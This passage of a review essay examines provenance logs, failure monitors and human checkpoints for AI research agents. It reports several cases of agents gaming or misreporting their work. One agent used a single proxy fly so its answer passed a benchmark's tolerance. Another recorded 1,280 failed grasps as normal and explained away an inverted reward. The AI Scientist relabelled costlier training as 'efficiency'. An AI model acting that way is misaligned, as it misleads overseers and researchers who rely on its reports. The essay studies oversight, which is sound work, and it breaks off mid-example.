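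A companion paper, *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), measures how well the monitor ranks moments shortly before a failure above safer ones. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores the proportion of moments that come shortly before a failure. The first version, from May, reported best scores of 0.90 on WebArena, 0.71 on τ²-Bench, 0.53 on SkillsBench and 0.56 on TerminalBench, while no language-model judge scored above 0.45. However, a good ranking did not guarantee a useful alarm. With false alarms on about 8% of successful runs, the WebArena monitor gave an early warning in fewer than 1% of failing runs, because many failures there become recognisable only near the end.

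The results below are from the September revision, for a monitor that looks three steps ahead and whose threshold allows false alarms on about 10% of successful runs. The lead is the average fraction of a failing run that remained when the alarm sounded, counting missed runs as zero.

| Benchmark | Random score | Monitor's score | Failing runs flagged | Successful runs flagged | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
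| WebArena | 0.30 | 0.84 | 51.4% | 7.4% | 3.5% |
| τ²-Bench | 0.09 | 0.70 | 99.7% | 12.3% | 16.5% |
| SkillsBench | 0.09 | 0.59 | 74.1% | 9.0% | 5.9% |
| TerminalBench | 0.07 | 0.56 | 96.4% | 9.5% | 22.4% |

This is an impressive failure alarm on two of the four benchmarks. It is less clear how well it would work in research, where each run may be new, because every task in the test data also appeared in the training data. Huang and colleagues have not measured performance on unfamiliar tasks or agents.

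The experiments do not show that investigators can estimate causal contribution during a run, although Hu and colleagues take them as evidence that they can. A contribution is the difference between the probability of an outcome given what the tool developer or the laboratory decided and its probability if they had decided differently. The monitor estimates something like the first probability but not the second. Its estimate can therefore help predict the outcome, but it does not help investigators decide who should answer for it.

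In Hu and colleagues' WebArena example, people decide who is responsible for each warning. About a quarter of the way through a run, the monitor gives a risk of 0.51 to a state that Hu and colleagues describe as a misaligned search query. They attribute this to the skill's developer, who had not specified the limits of retrieval. They attribute another warning, for switching to an outside search engine, to the platform operator, who had not restricted navigation. These readings are plausible, but a poor query could also be the fault of the model or of the user who worded the task. A single coder wrote the state descriptions.

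Task failure is also a poor proxy for harm. In the September version, Huang and colleagues checked 359 retail customer-service runs against five written rules, one of which restricts where an agent may send a refund. Of the 265 runs that the benchmark counted as successful, 21 broke at least one rule. Checking a record against rules may be a better use of it than estimating contributions. When a rule is explicit, an auditor can find the step that broke it without knowing how likely the harm would have been without that step.

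### Records in place of reputations

Human researchers have long worked without recording every step. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML, explains why agents may need different treatment. People accept a colleague's imperfect account of her reasoning because she has a reputation to lose, others can question her, and the scientific community can exclude her for misconduct. Peer review and contribution statements did not remove these checks. An agent has no reputation and cannot be punished, and its answers to questions may not reflect how it reached the result. Mo therefore calls observable workflows "the technical substitute for social accountability".

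Mo argues that a record should preserve which data supported which conclusion and which experiment tested which hypothesis, and does not ask anyone to understand what happens inside the model. The software must capture these links as the work proceeds, because no one can document 10,000 configurations the morning after an agent has explored them. Mo draws on the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's distinction between how someone discovers an idea and how they justify it. Kekulé said that he found the structure of benzene in a dream, but chemists did not need a record of the dream because they could test the structure. Under Mo's proposal, people would review an agent's work at set points, such as the move from exploration to testing. Automated checks would come first, then people would inspect flagged items and a random sample, and the most important claims would get a full review.

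A record can only partly substitute for trust in a colleague. Instead of asking, a reader of the invented study could look up whether the agent had seen results from the third dataset before dropping it. But a record does not replace the threat of punishment, because an agent has no career at stake, and logging its mistakes changes nothing until a person reads the log and acts. Mo seems to accept this, writing that "humans remain accountable" and calling for standards that name the person who must verify each AI contribution. Mo adds that having AI check AI only defers the problem until it reaches human judgment. The record therefore stands in for trust between the researcher and her agent, while the old sanctions still hold the researcher accountable to her readers.

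Mo accepts that logging has drawbacks. Logs take up storage and can expose sensitive data, small research groups may struggle to afford the infrastructure, and researchers may avoid exploring half-formed ideas if somebody might inspect them later.

Even so, Mo's comparison gives the best reason to think that agents make records more necessary. If a student drops a dataset and writes nothing down, an investigator can ask the student, a labmate or the supervisor who approved it. If an agent drops one while working overnight, there is nobody to ask, and if the harness did not store what the agent had seen by then, that evidence may not exist anywhere.

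### Who did the work and who checked it

Stoyanov and Ilieva (2026), in *Ethical LLM-Assisted Research*, oppose the idea that the record of who did what should decide who answers. They describe any candidate claim *g* with four quantities. *O(g)* is its provenance, a number from 0 for purely human work to 1 for work done entirely by language models. *V(g)* is 1 if a person has completed the checks that the claim requires and 0 otherwise. *P(g)* is 1 if someone presents the claim as warranted. *R(g)* is the set of people who take responsibility for presenting it. Their central condition is:

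```
P(g) = 1  requires  V(g) = 1  and at least one person in R(g),
whatever the value of O(g) between 0 and 1
```

Provenance and verification can vary independently, so knowing how much of the work a machine did does not tell us whether anyone verified it, or vice versa. If an agent produces a claim alone and a researcher then checks it thoroughly, *O* and *V* are both 1. If another researcher writes a claim without help and never checks it, both are 0. Of the two researchers, only the first is entitled to present the claim as warranted.

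The condition is necessary but not sufficient. Completed checks may show that the claim is unsupported, and the researcher must then revise or abandon it. Stoyanov and Ilieva also require her to keep effective control during the research, with the practical ability to correct, redirect or reject what the agent does. Anyone in *R(g)* must be able to understand and defend the claim, as Mirończuk also requires, and be ready to reconsider it when challenged. Language models are excluded only because the definition restricts the set to humans.

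This account does not assign shares of 0.40 and 0.50 for the false claim about training schedules. The laboratory was wrong to present the claim before anyone had checked whether the tuning was equal, whatever the tool developer had done. It must answer to readers for the whole claim. The tool developer may still owe the laboratory part of the cost of the error, much as a restaurant answers to a sick customer and then takes up the matter with its supplier.

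The two accounts also conflict less than their wording suggests, because they use "provenance" for different things. Stoyanov and Ilieva mean a single number, which cannot show whether anyone did the checking. Hu and colleagues mean a detailed causal history, which a researcher may well need in order to check anything. Stoyanov and Ilieva ask for something similar, an "epistemic record" in which the AI system notes its intermediate claims and their grounds as it works. The researcher later follows these claims in order and asks for more detail wherever a step is unclear.

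They insist, however, that such a record does not establish that the claim is valid. A survey of tracing methods, *From Agent Traces to Trust* by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), likewise notes that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it, and that a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without giving any support for it. In the invented study, a perfect causal history would link the published claim to the tuning tool's results, even though those results gave no reason to believe the claim.

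The weak point in Stoyanov and Ilieva's account is *V(g)*, which treats checking as either complete or incomplete. The author making a claim largely decides which checks it requires and whether she has done them. A journal that wanted more than her word would need evidence of her own work, such as which sources she inspected and which calculations she reproduced. Stoyanov and Ilieva's epistemic record includes these details, but most agent logs would not, because they cover only what the agent did.

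### Necessary for some purposes, sufficient for none

*Auditable Agents* by Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gives the most careful defence of the claim that responsibility needs records, arguing that "no agent system can be accountable without auditability". In their view, an auditor must be able to establish what happened, in what context, whether it complied with a stated rule, who was responsible and whether anyone has tampered with the evidence. They also prove that if a rule depends on information missing from every relevant log entry, nobody can decide from the log whether the system followed the rule, however many other events the log records.

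A laboratory might, for example, forbid agents to drop a dataset after seeing results from it. If the log records when the agent dropped the dataset but not when it read the results, a reviewer cannot tell from the log whether the agent broke the rule, however many entries it has about memory use and file names.

This argument succeeds, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the slogan. Nian and colleagues call accountability achievable when an auditor can reach a verdict from the record alone, so their definition partly assumes the need for a record. Their experiments suggest that investigators can recover some information about responsibility when conventional logs are missing. Hu and colleagues say that a list of who built and maintains each component is enough to identify the responsible parties, even without full provenance. An author who signed a false paper must answer for it whether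 or not her harness kept a log.

A person can be responsible without any provenance record. But a record is necessary to divide responsibility fairly among several parties, or to show that an agent broke a particular rule, when there is no other evidence. Agents that work unobserved will often leave no other evidence. The record doesn't have to quantify each party's causal contribution, since investigators of human misconduct regularly reach fair conclusions without doing so.

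The claim that records are sufficient fails more plainly. Even in an example with perfect measurements, people had to use judgment to choose the remainder, the baseline and the standard of foresight. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows what else is missing from records. The paper extends the framework of *Auditable Agents*, so here defenders of records point out this limit.

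In their constructed case, a firm says a person approves every external email its agent sends. An auditor compares the agent's log with the logs of two other systems, one that issues permissions and one that delivers mail. For one email, all three logs agree. For another, the agent's log contains a confirmation under a user's name, but the permission system has no matching approval, and this one exception contradicts the firm's claim. Even with every record, the auditor could not establish what the user understood when confirming the email or who is legally responsible for it.

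The same limit applies to a researcher who approves a manuscript. A complete log might show that she opened the results at 9:02 and approved the text at 9:40. Somebody would still have to ask her whether she noticed that one schedule had received more tuning than the other, because the log would not record that.

If nobody had to answer for a result when the laboratory kept no usable log, laboratories would have a reason to record as little as possible. Hu and colleagues do not excuse a company for ignorance it could have avoided, and the same principle could apply to logs. A laboratory without a usable log would answer for the whole result unless it could show that another party contributed. It would then have a reason to keep good records, because it might need them to prove that the tuning tool's default had caused the error.

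## Can people still exercise judgment over research done at machine speed?

If the laboratory has kept a good log, the researcher who arrives after the overnight run can in principle find out why a dataset disappeared. Whether she does depends on the log's length, whether she knows what to look for, and how many other runs finished that night. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, watched people attempt this kind of checking in a computational biology laboratory.

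### Checking agents in a biology laboratory

The laboratory's biologists and computer scientists test coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on routine work such as computing a summary statistic or updating a results file, to see whether the agents can do it using methods scientists would accept as sound. They set the conditions in advance, let the agent run, then review its output and logs. Passi and Singh observed the team's debates and talked with its members, so they offer detailed cases rather than error rates.

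In one task, the agent had to analyse the movement of fruit flies while a small light went on and off. It was supposed to average each fly's speed with the light on and with it off, and then average across the flies. When the researchers went through the run, they found that the agent had instead used one heavily labelled fly to represent the whole group, which made the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". Because that fly happened to move at about the average speed, the answers fell within the benchmark's tolerance, and a team that checked only the answers would have passed them. The same shortcut could give a badly wrong answer on another video, and even here it hid how much the flies differed.

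The audit worked, but it took several experts to examine one small task. Passi and Singh also cite a study of Magentic-One, a team of five agents. The agents exchanged 90 messages to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east, a question with a one-line answer. The messages totaled 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

The evidence on live monitoring is thinner, because this team does not watch agents while they work, but Passi and Singh describe a plot that could help someone who did. The agent had to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as planted or swinging. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so if the two lines on the plot do not alternate too, something has gone wrong. A biologist can see this in seconds. But the lead researcher also described an error that the plot would miss. Python numbers frames from zero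 and MATLAB from one, and an agent that moves data between them carelessly will shift every label by one frame. The code still runs and the lines still alternate, so catching the error takes a test built for the purpose, such as a comparison with a clip labelled by hand.

The team also argued about steering, or shaping the work before it starts. A minimal prompt gave the agent the goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and helper functions. The project's supervisor worried that the maximal prompt would "smuggle a solution" into the test. Giving the agent that much help is not cheating in ordinary research, but whoever writes the maximal prompt has already done much of the thinking. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt and cost more to run with the maximal one.

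Reusable instructions could reduce the work of writing prompts. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* describes agent skills, often simple text files, that pass on some of a scientist's unwritten know-how. An instruction such as "Average within each fly first" would fit easily into one. However, *SciΠvot* (2026), which tests agents on the judgments a principal investigator makes, warns that models follow instructions less reliably as the number of instructions grows. Also, a laboratory can write rules only for failures that somebody has thought of.

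### What scientists want to check

Ai2 interviewed scientists in the natural, applied and social sciences. Many wanted AI to handle large datasets, code, documentation and administrative chores. Several said they check AI answers against the original publications because they worry about subtle mistakes in confident responses and about tools that retrieve only the studies supporting a favoured hypothesis. Ai2 groups the interviewees' concerns under validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency.

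A correct answer is not enough to judge an agent's work, because the agent might have reached it by reading confidential files that the researcher never authorised it to open, or by a method that nobody can inspect. Ai2 therefore proposes benchmarks, which do not exist yet, to test whether an agent overlooks contradictory evidence or opens files it is not permitted to read. It wants scientists to help design them.

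Scientists would rather not delegate some tasks to AI at all. In *Beyond the Desk*, Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who work in laboratories and in the field. The interviewees included neuroscientists who implant sensors in rodents' brains and consider the surgery too high-stakes to risk an AI error.

Both studies report what small groups want, which may differ from what they do when they are tired. Ai2 also drew its interviewees from an existing survey network, so they may have thought more about AI than their colleagues have. Still, two of them raised a problem that better access to logs would not solve. An early-career biologist was deliberately limiting AI use while learning skills to pass on to future students. Another researcher asked whether a correct result was enough if the person who obtained it had learned nothing.

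### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge analysed this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and other automated systems. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate, and leave the operator to do the rest and watch the machine. She must take over when something unusual happens, which is when the work is hardest, but she is out of practice because the machine normally does the work. People are also bad at watching, since their attention to a display on which little happens fades within about half an hour. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the most investment in training.

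In the invented study, a researcher who had tuned many training schedules by hand might notice that the standard one had stopped improving suspiciously early, but she might miss this after two years of leaving the tuning to agents. *Research with AI Agents*, an article on pathology research, advises teachers to keep teaching skills that no longer seem necessary, because someone who has never designed an analysis cannot judge whether an agent is doing it correctly.

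Greater reliability helps oversight less than one might expect. Suppose one run in 200 contains a serious error. A researcher who reads one run a week will wait almost four years, on average, to see an error, and by then will probably have stopped looking closely. If her agents finish 200 runs a week, she has to find about one serious error among them every week. Passi and Singh also think highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones.

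Ding and colleagues conclude that human oversight is a verification stage whose reliability also has to be established. They note that people who run research agents rarely measure whether reviewers trust the output to the right degree. A laboratory could measure this by planting known errors in some runs and counting how many its reviewers catch.

### The moral crumple zone

A reviewer who misses an error under these conditions may also take the blame for it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argues that the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and its makers. Her cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447.

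A university might buy an agent and tell a postdoc to approve 40 of its analyses a day. Her screen shows the results and an approval button, but not the procedure. One analysis uses a single fly to represent the whole group, and that fly is unusual. After publication, another laboratory cannot reproduce the finding, and the retraction notice names the postdoc. She shares the blame because she could have refused to publish work she had not understood. But the university set the quota and chose the software, and the developer decided what the screen would show.

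Passi and Singh would also give those other parties duties. Developers should let a user click on part of an output and see the steps behind it. Institutions should require access to relevant logs as a condition of adopting an agent, and give reviewers enough time, training and authority to halt or rerun the work. These recommendations follow sensibly from the cases, though Passi and Singh have not tested whether these measures reduce errors. The measures would at least make it fairer to blame a reviewer who had the means to find an error and did not use them.

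### Where to put the human decision

The simplest way to keep a person involved is to stop between stages. *Agent Laboratory* (2025) describes an early system whose co-pilot mode paused after each subtask so that a person could let it continue or send the work back with notes. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) suggests what to check at each pause. After the literature search, the researcher should check that the papers exist and that no important ones are missing. After the code is written, she should check that it matches the intended design and doesn't leak test data into training. She should then check whether the numbers make sense and, finally, whether the draft's claims are supported.

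*NORA* (2026) presents an agent for spatial data science that halts by default when a manuscript or experiment falls below a set threshold. A researcher can change the threshold or continue anyway. *NORA* reports that the checkpoints "performed effectively" in case studies, but a comparison with the same studies run without checkpoints would be better evidence.

*AutoResearchClaw* (2026) lets the researcher choose how often the system stops:

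| Mode | Where a person intervenes |
|---|---|
| Full-Auto | Nowhere |
| Gate-Only | Literature screening, experiment design and final quality review |
| Thorough | Every boundary between phases |
| CoPilot | Six decision points, including the hypothesis, the experiment design and the draft |
| Step-by-Step | Every stage |
| Pre-Experiment | Literature screening, hypothesis and experiment design |
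| Post-Experiment | Analysis of results, draft and quality check |

The number of pauses in each run limits how many runs one person can supervise. If each pause takes half an hour, a researcher with 30 hours a week could handle 20 runs in Gate-Only mode, which has three pauses per run. If she had to approve 20 stages in each run, she could handle only three runs. *AutoResearchClaw* argues that expertise is most valuable at a few important decisions. The last two modes are meant to test this by separating the value of early advice from that of late advice.

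The developers compared all seven modes in an ablation, an experiment that adds or removes parts of a system to see what each contributes. They used scripted experts instead of working scientists. This design can show where good advice helps, but it cannot measure the human weaknesses that Bainbridge described, because scripted experts do not get tired or approve drafts without reading them.

### The human as final adversary

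*AGON* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) keeps people out of routine work almost entirely. Its system pairs each agent that produces something, such as a proposal or an experiment, with a critic that looks for faults in it. The human sets the critics' standards, settles questions the agents cannot, and acts as the "final adversary", who can stop any work from advancing. The system messages the human only at infrequent milestones or when it is stuck. It has run thousands of iterations across more than ten fields without any human-written code.

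Sun and colleagues sorted the failures they saw into 22 types. Six are obvious, and a fresh agent can find another six by inspecting the whole workspace. Only a scientist who knows the field can find the remaining ten. In one robotics project, the robot never touched its target in 1,280 attempts, but the system recorded every attempt as completed normally. Videos showed grippers closing on empty air, and the agents treated them as normal evidence. In another project, a reward was inverted, so a search kept expanding its worst option. The agent gave a plausible explanation for the poor results, based on exploration, and never inspected the reward.

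Sun and colleagues classify 16 of the 22 problem types as needing some human help. Five of these need continuous monitoring, because otherwise nobody would know the problem had occurred. This fits badly with a human role designed around minimal interruption. A final adversary who checks the work only at milestones may be able to reject a bad paper, but she could miss an agent quietly relaxing its definition of success.

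The classification comes from experience with deployments, not a controlled comparison. It is also inconsistent about premature abandonment of an idea, which one table lists as visible and fixable by another critic and a second lists as invisible with no current fix. Sun and colleagues expect the boundary to move as models improve. The list is most useful as a guide to where a scientist should look now, starting with raw data and videos.

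### A scientist and a team of agents at an X-ray facility

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed measurements of work shared between people and agents. In three sessions at a synchrotron, a machine that produces intense X-rays, one scientist directed a team of agents to map how tiny rods arrange themselves in a film. A lead agent passed tasks to others that ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and drew live plots. The scientist could redirect the experiment at any time.

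A basic experiment of this kind had previously taken about six hours to set up and typically needed three experts. With the agents, one scientist set it up in about two hours, and Luthra and colleagues estimate it would take one hour now that the connections exist. When the scientist asked for a change, such as a new objective or search region, the first measurement under the new settings came a median of 22 minutes later.

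The scientist wrote less than 1% of the text by token count but made 31–38% of the decisions. When someone other than the proposer decided on an idea, it was the scientist 51–55% of the time. Agents also caught some of the scientist's mistakes, including a wrong data folder and a value off by a factor of ten.

Errors introduced by others and caught by the scientist made up 18% of corrections in the first session, 8% in the second and 18% in the third. The scientist caught many of these by looking at plots. In the third session, the lead agent had confirmed that the instrument could move in steps as small as 0.01 mm. The setting was right but had no effect. The scientist noticed that the measured points still lay on a 0.05 mm grid, and another agent then found and corrected the fault in the code.

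Luthra and colleagues reconstructed the corrections from transcripts, so these percentages leave out errors that nobody noticed and are not detection rates. A language model did most of the labelling, and human annotators confirmed between 62% and 86% of the sampled chains of events. The study covered one scientist at one facility and had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much the human contribution improved the results.

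The pace of the work probably helped as well. The agents shared one instrument and one sample, so they had to take measurements in sequence, and a person could follow along on a screen. An autonomous research system that runs hundreds of computational studies in parallel has no such limit. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026) presents a display for that situation and applies it to papers written by FARS. An automated reviewer gave most of the papers middling scores, so a researcher has to choose which of many acceptable-looking papers to spend time on. A score based on the finished paper could easily miss something like the proxy fly.

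### The release of 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took as much computing power as about three hours of thinking by its ChatGPT Pro service. An expert who needed only one working day per manuscript would take about three years to check them all.

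OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated the argument in one manuscript and a construction on which the other two depended. The quick correction was encouraging. But three withdrawals in a day are little evidence of how many errors remain, since nobody could have read the rest carefully by then.

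OpenAI also released 10 summaries of the model's reasoning, and proofs of many of the results in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check that every step follows from the definitions and axioms. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, puts the share of papers with Lean code at about 45%. None of the three withdrawn papers came with Lean code. A formal version of the faulty argument would not have compiled, so people no longer need to look for this kind of mistake by hand.

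### What a proof check leaves to people

A successful check establishes that the formal statement is true. (Lean has had a bug that affected this guarantee, but such bugs are a much smaller worry than human or AI error in an ordinary proof.) Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement is the one the paper claims to prove. Xena illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. A careless Lean version uses natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. That version is false because *a*, *b* and *c* can all be zero.

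Someone would notice that slip as soon as they tried to prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. If the code covered only exponents divisible by four, for example, the computer would accept a valid proof, because Fermat proved that case. Only a reader who compared the code with the paper would know that most of the theorem was missing.

In OpenAI's release, too, some of the Lean code does not state the main result of the paper it accompanies, although the company did not claim that it did. Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code and about 38 such cases. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem matches a corollary in the paper. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) describes a narrower gap in a December release. Lean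 accepted a proof that one exotic four-dimensional sphere exists, which is enough to disprove the smooth Poincaré conjecture in that dimension. The accompanying manuscripts also claim that infinitely many exist, which the accepted proof does not cover.

Even reading a theorem's formal statement can be a lot of work. The company Axiom has produced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of a major branch of algebra. The definitions needed to understand what it proved take up about 5,600 lines of code, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. Checking a proof can also require more than an ordinary computer. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, and the same author could compile it only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

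Mathematicians may learn very little from a correct theorem. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) call OpenAI's results astonishing and important but most of the written explanations "impenetrable". They describe a team working on a sphere-packing theorem that received AI-generated formal code, tried to clean it up, and found it easier to start again with AI's help. By contrast, mathematicians have built on OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A computer can check both kinds of proof, but people have to work out which ideas are worth reusing. STOC's video requirement tests for that sort of understanding, which a proof check cannot provide.

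Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "The beginning, not the completion". OpenAI has promised clearer papers and is funding workshops on major results produced by AI, which is a sensible use of the time that formal checking saves.

Most sciences have no equivalent of Lean for their main claims. A program can confirm that an agent ran the statistical test it reported, but it cannot prove that 400 simulated farmers resemble real ones. A statistically surprising pattern may also be useless. When researchers at Providence, an American health system, tried Ai2's AutoDiscovery, it found hypotheses that were statistically surprising but made little biological or clinical sense until the researchers supplied context.

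Partial checks are still useful. *Research with AI Agents* observes that automated testing moves human work from reading each line of code to choosing what the test should require. A test that compared each fly's average with values calculated by hand would have caught the error in the proxy-fly analysis immediately, and could run on thousands of analyses overnight. Somebody who knows the field has to write that test, and Bainbridge's warning about lost practice applies to them too.

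## What must a trace record to explain a changed claim or plan?

A reviewer has to read the trace to learn why an agent dropped a dataset or softened a claim, because a test can catch a wrong average but cannot explain those decisions. In *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention*, Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) published the trace of an agent that worked alone for about nine and a half hours on a theoretical question about language models. The trace contains 272 messages and 949 tool calls, including 387 shell commands and 307 file edits. When they sorted the shell commands by purpose, they left 14 unclassified because their wording alone did not make it clear.

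Before Lean confirmed the theorems, the agent proposed a new bound and then removed it because an existing one was stronger. It also repeated a wrong explanation before correcting it. The log contains all of this, but Viswanathan and colleagues report that it takes substantial review to work out which approaches advanced, which failed and which the agent gave up. The agent helped by keeping a registry of thirteen families of approach, with the status of each.

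### What logs and records of origin leave out

A log can list every action and still omit the reasons. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of an agent that investigates a database failure twice. In one run, it checks the program that accepts connections because it is working through the system layer by layer, and in the other because of a clue in the error message. The tool calls are identical. The model's messages may explain the difference, but they may also omit the reason or give one made up afterwards.

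The same thing can happen in research, where it matters more. An agent might repeat an experiment because its plan called for five repetitions, or because the first result was disappointing. The commands would look the same, but a reader should trust the result much less in the second case.

A trace that records only what each item came from cannot show whether the item is sound. Yin, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* that a sentence can derive from a draft without being supported by the data it mentions. Likewise, a program can descend from a good earlier version while its own high score comes from an unreliable evaluator, and a new plan can follow from a person's instruction but violate the constraint she cared about.

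*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from The AI Scientist. The system was supposed to reduce the computation needed to train a model without losing accuracy. Its method improved accuracy but needed 23% more computation and 18% more time, and the manuscript presented this as improved training efficiency. The logs recorded what had run and what came out, but not why the system had started to count accuracy as efficiency, and independent evaluators spent hours reconstructing what had happened.

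Rasheed and colleagues take this as a reply to practitioners who think timestamped logs are enough. It is a good reply, but the evaluators did eventually find the problem. Logs often contain enough for a determined expert to work out what went wrong. A separate record of reasons is worth having if it saves most of the hours the expert would spend doing so, or if it preserves something the expert could not have worked out.

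### The Argonne profile

Yin and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory propose a minimum format for such records, called an observability profile. It is an append-only list of events, so a system can add to the history but not edit it. Views of the current state, such as a list of accepted claims, are computed from the events. Ordinary logs can stay where they are, and the finished record can be exported to PROV.

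| Record | What it describes | Minimum fields |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | One version of anything a reviewer may want to inspect, such as a draft, dataset, plan or claim | Identifier, run, kind, time of creation, link to the content or a hash of it |
| Operator | An event that makes new individuals from old ones or acts on an existing record | Identifier, type, parents, children, stream that performed it, time |
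| Fitness record | A score or verdict on one individual | Individual judged, evaluator and its version, value or verdict, time |
| Evidence binding | A link from a claim to its evidence | Claim, evidence, location within the evidence, value extracted or rule applied, role of the evidence |
| Archive event | A change to a selected set, such as the accepted claims | Archive, member, addition or removal, rule applied, time |
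| Steering command | An instruction from a person or another outside source | Identifier, issuer, target, type of instruction, link to its effect |
| Run and stream | One autonomous process, and one agent, instrument or person within it | Identifiers, who started the run, any parent run |

A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, so it changes if the file changes. Operators list parents and children, so software can build the lineage, or family tree of individuals, without a separate record.

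The most useful choice in this design is to give each claim its own identifier, so that evidence and verdicts can be attached to it and a reviewer can follow it from draft to draft. In an ordinary manuscript, a claim is only a few words in a paragraph, and it disappears when somebody rewrites the paragraph. If a later check contradicts a claim in this system, the system adds the new verdict, and perhaps a corrected claim, while keeping the old claim in the log.

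Yin and colleagues add five integrity rules:

1. Every reference must lead to an earlier item in the log or carry a label marking it as an import from outside.
2. Derivation must never run in a circle. If an agent rewrites its own prompt, the result counts as a new version of the agent.
3. Every final claim must have an evidence binding, a failed verification or an explicit label saying that it is unsupported.
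4. Every verdict must name the individual it judges and the version of the evaluator.
5. Redaction may hide the content of an event but not the fact that it occurred.

The last rule lets a reviewer tell private evidence from missing evidence, which matters when a laboratory works with patient data. A claim bound to the wrong table would still satisfy the third rule. Software can check all five rules without assessing the science, so passing them shows only that the record is complete enough to inspect.

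Yin and colleagues have not yet tested whether the proposed profile helps reviewers. They suggest measuring how quickly reviewers find unsupported claims with and without it, and comparing it with the best existing records rather than a deliberately weak alternative.

### A claim of 87.4 and a table that says 84.7

One of their short examples concerns a wrong number in a manuscript. Written out as events, with a correction added at the end, it looks like this:

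```
draft_4      individual   manuscript draft
extract      operator     draft_4 -> claim_23
claim_23     individual   "The method scores 87.4"
binding_1    evidence     claim_23 -> run7_metrics, score = 84.7
check_1      fitness      claim_23, metric_checker_v2: fail
                          (claimed 87.4, observed 84.7)
revise       operator     claim_23 -> claim_24, context: check_1
claim_24     individual   "The method scores 84.7"
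```

A plain log would contain the prompt that produced the draft and the call that opened the results file. A reviewer who already doubted the number could search the log and find 84.7. She could not easily find every number in the paper that disagrees with its source, because the log does not mark which sentences are claims or which file each claim relies on.

A provenance graph could reassure a reader despite the error, because it would show that the writing step used the right file, run7_metrics. The graph would look the same if the agent had copied the number correctly. The evidence binding stores the value along with the file, so a simple program can compare the two numbers and find the error. It can do the same for thousands of other claims.

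The reason record matters when the number changes. Suppose a reviewer sees 87.4 in one draft and 84.7 in a later one. The agent may have corrected a copying error, or it may have rerun the experiment and got a worse result. If it reran the experiment, she would want to see both runs and know why the agent preferred the later one. The events above show that it corrected a copying error, since the revision followed a failed check against a table that had not changed.

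They do not explain how 87.4 got into the draft. The last two digits look swapped, but a reviewer would have to check the detailed log to be sure.

### A plan with three possible causes

Changes of plan are harder to explain because several things often happen at once. Yin and colleagues sketch a case in which an experiment fails, a critic agent writes a review, a person changes the priorities, and the planner then replaces its first plan with a second. The invented study of training schedules can supply the details, if the researcher sends one instruction before she goes to bed:

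```
plan_1       individual   compare the schedules on datasets A, B and C
run_C        individual   log of a failed run: out of memory
review_5     individual   critic suggests smaller batches for C
command_2    steering     researcher to planner: "finish by morning"
                          effect: revise_plan
revise_plan  operator     plan_1 -> plan_2
                          context: run_C, review_5
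plan_2       individual   compare the schedules on datasets A and B
```

This is much better than a chat transcript because a reviewer can quickly find the revision and see what information the planner had. But the reviewer still can't tell why the planner dropped dataset C. The planner may have calculated that smaller batches would take another night, in which case the researcher's instruction was decisive and the researcher should be ready to defend the omission. Or the planner may have ignored the critic's suggestion even though there was plenty of time to follow it.

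The profile does not settle what a trace must record to explain a change, because an operator's minimum fields do not include a reason. A binding can record why a piece of evidence supports a claim, but a revision lists only its context, and Yin and colleagues note that context does not imply derivation. Similarly, a PROV record that something was used does not establish that it changed the result.

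Vispute and Kadam's design, the Agent Execution Record, has fields for the missing information. At every step the agent writes down its intent, what it observed and what it inferred. Each new plan names the plan it supersedes, the step that triggered the revision and the rationale. The final verdict lists the alternatives that the agent rejected, with a reason for each and a pointer to the step that ruled it out. For the study of training schedules, the entry might read:

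```
plan_2       supersedes: plan_1
             trigger:    command_2
             rationale:  smaller batches would fit C in memory
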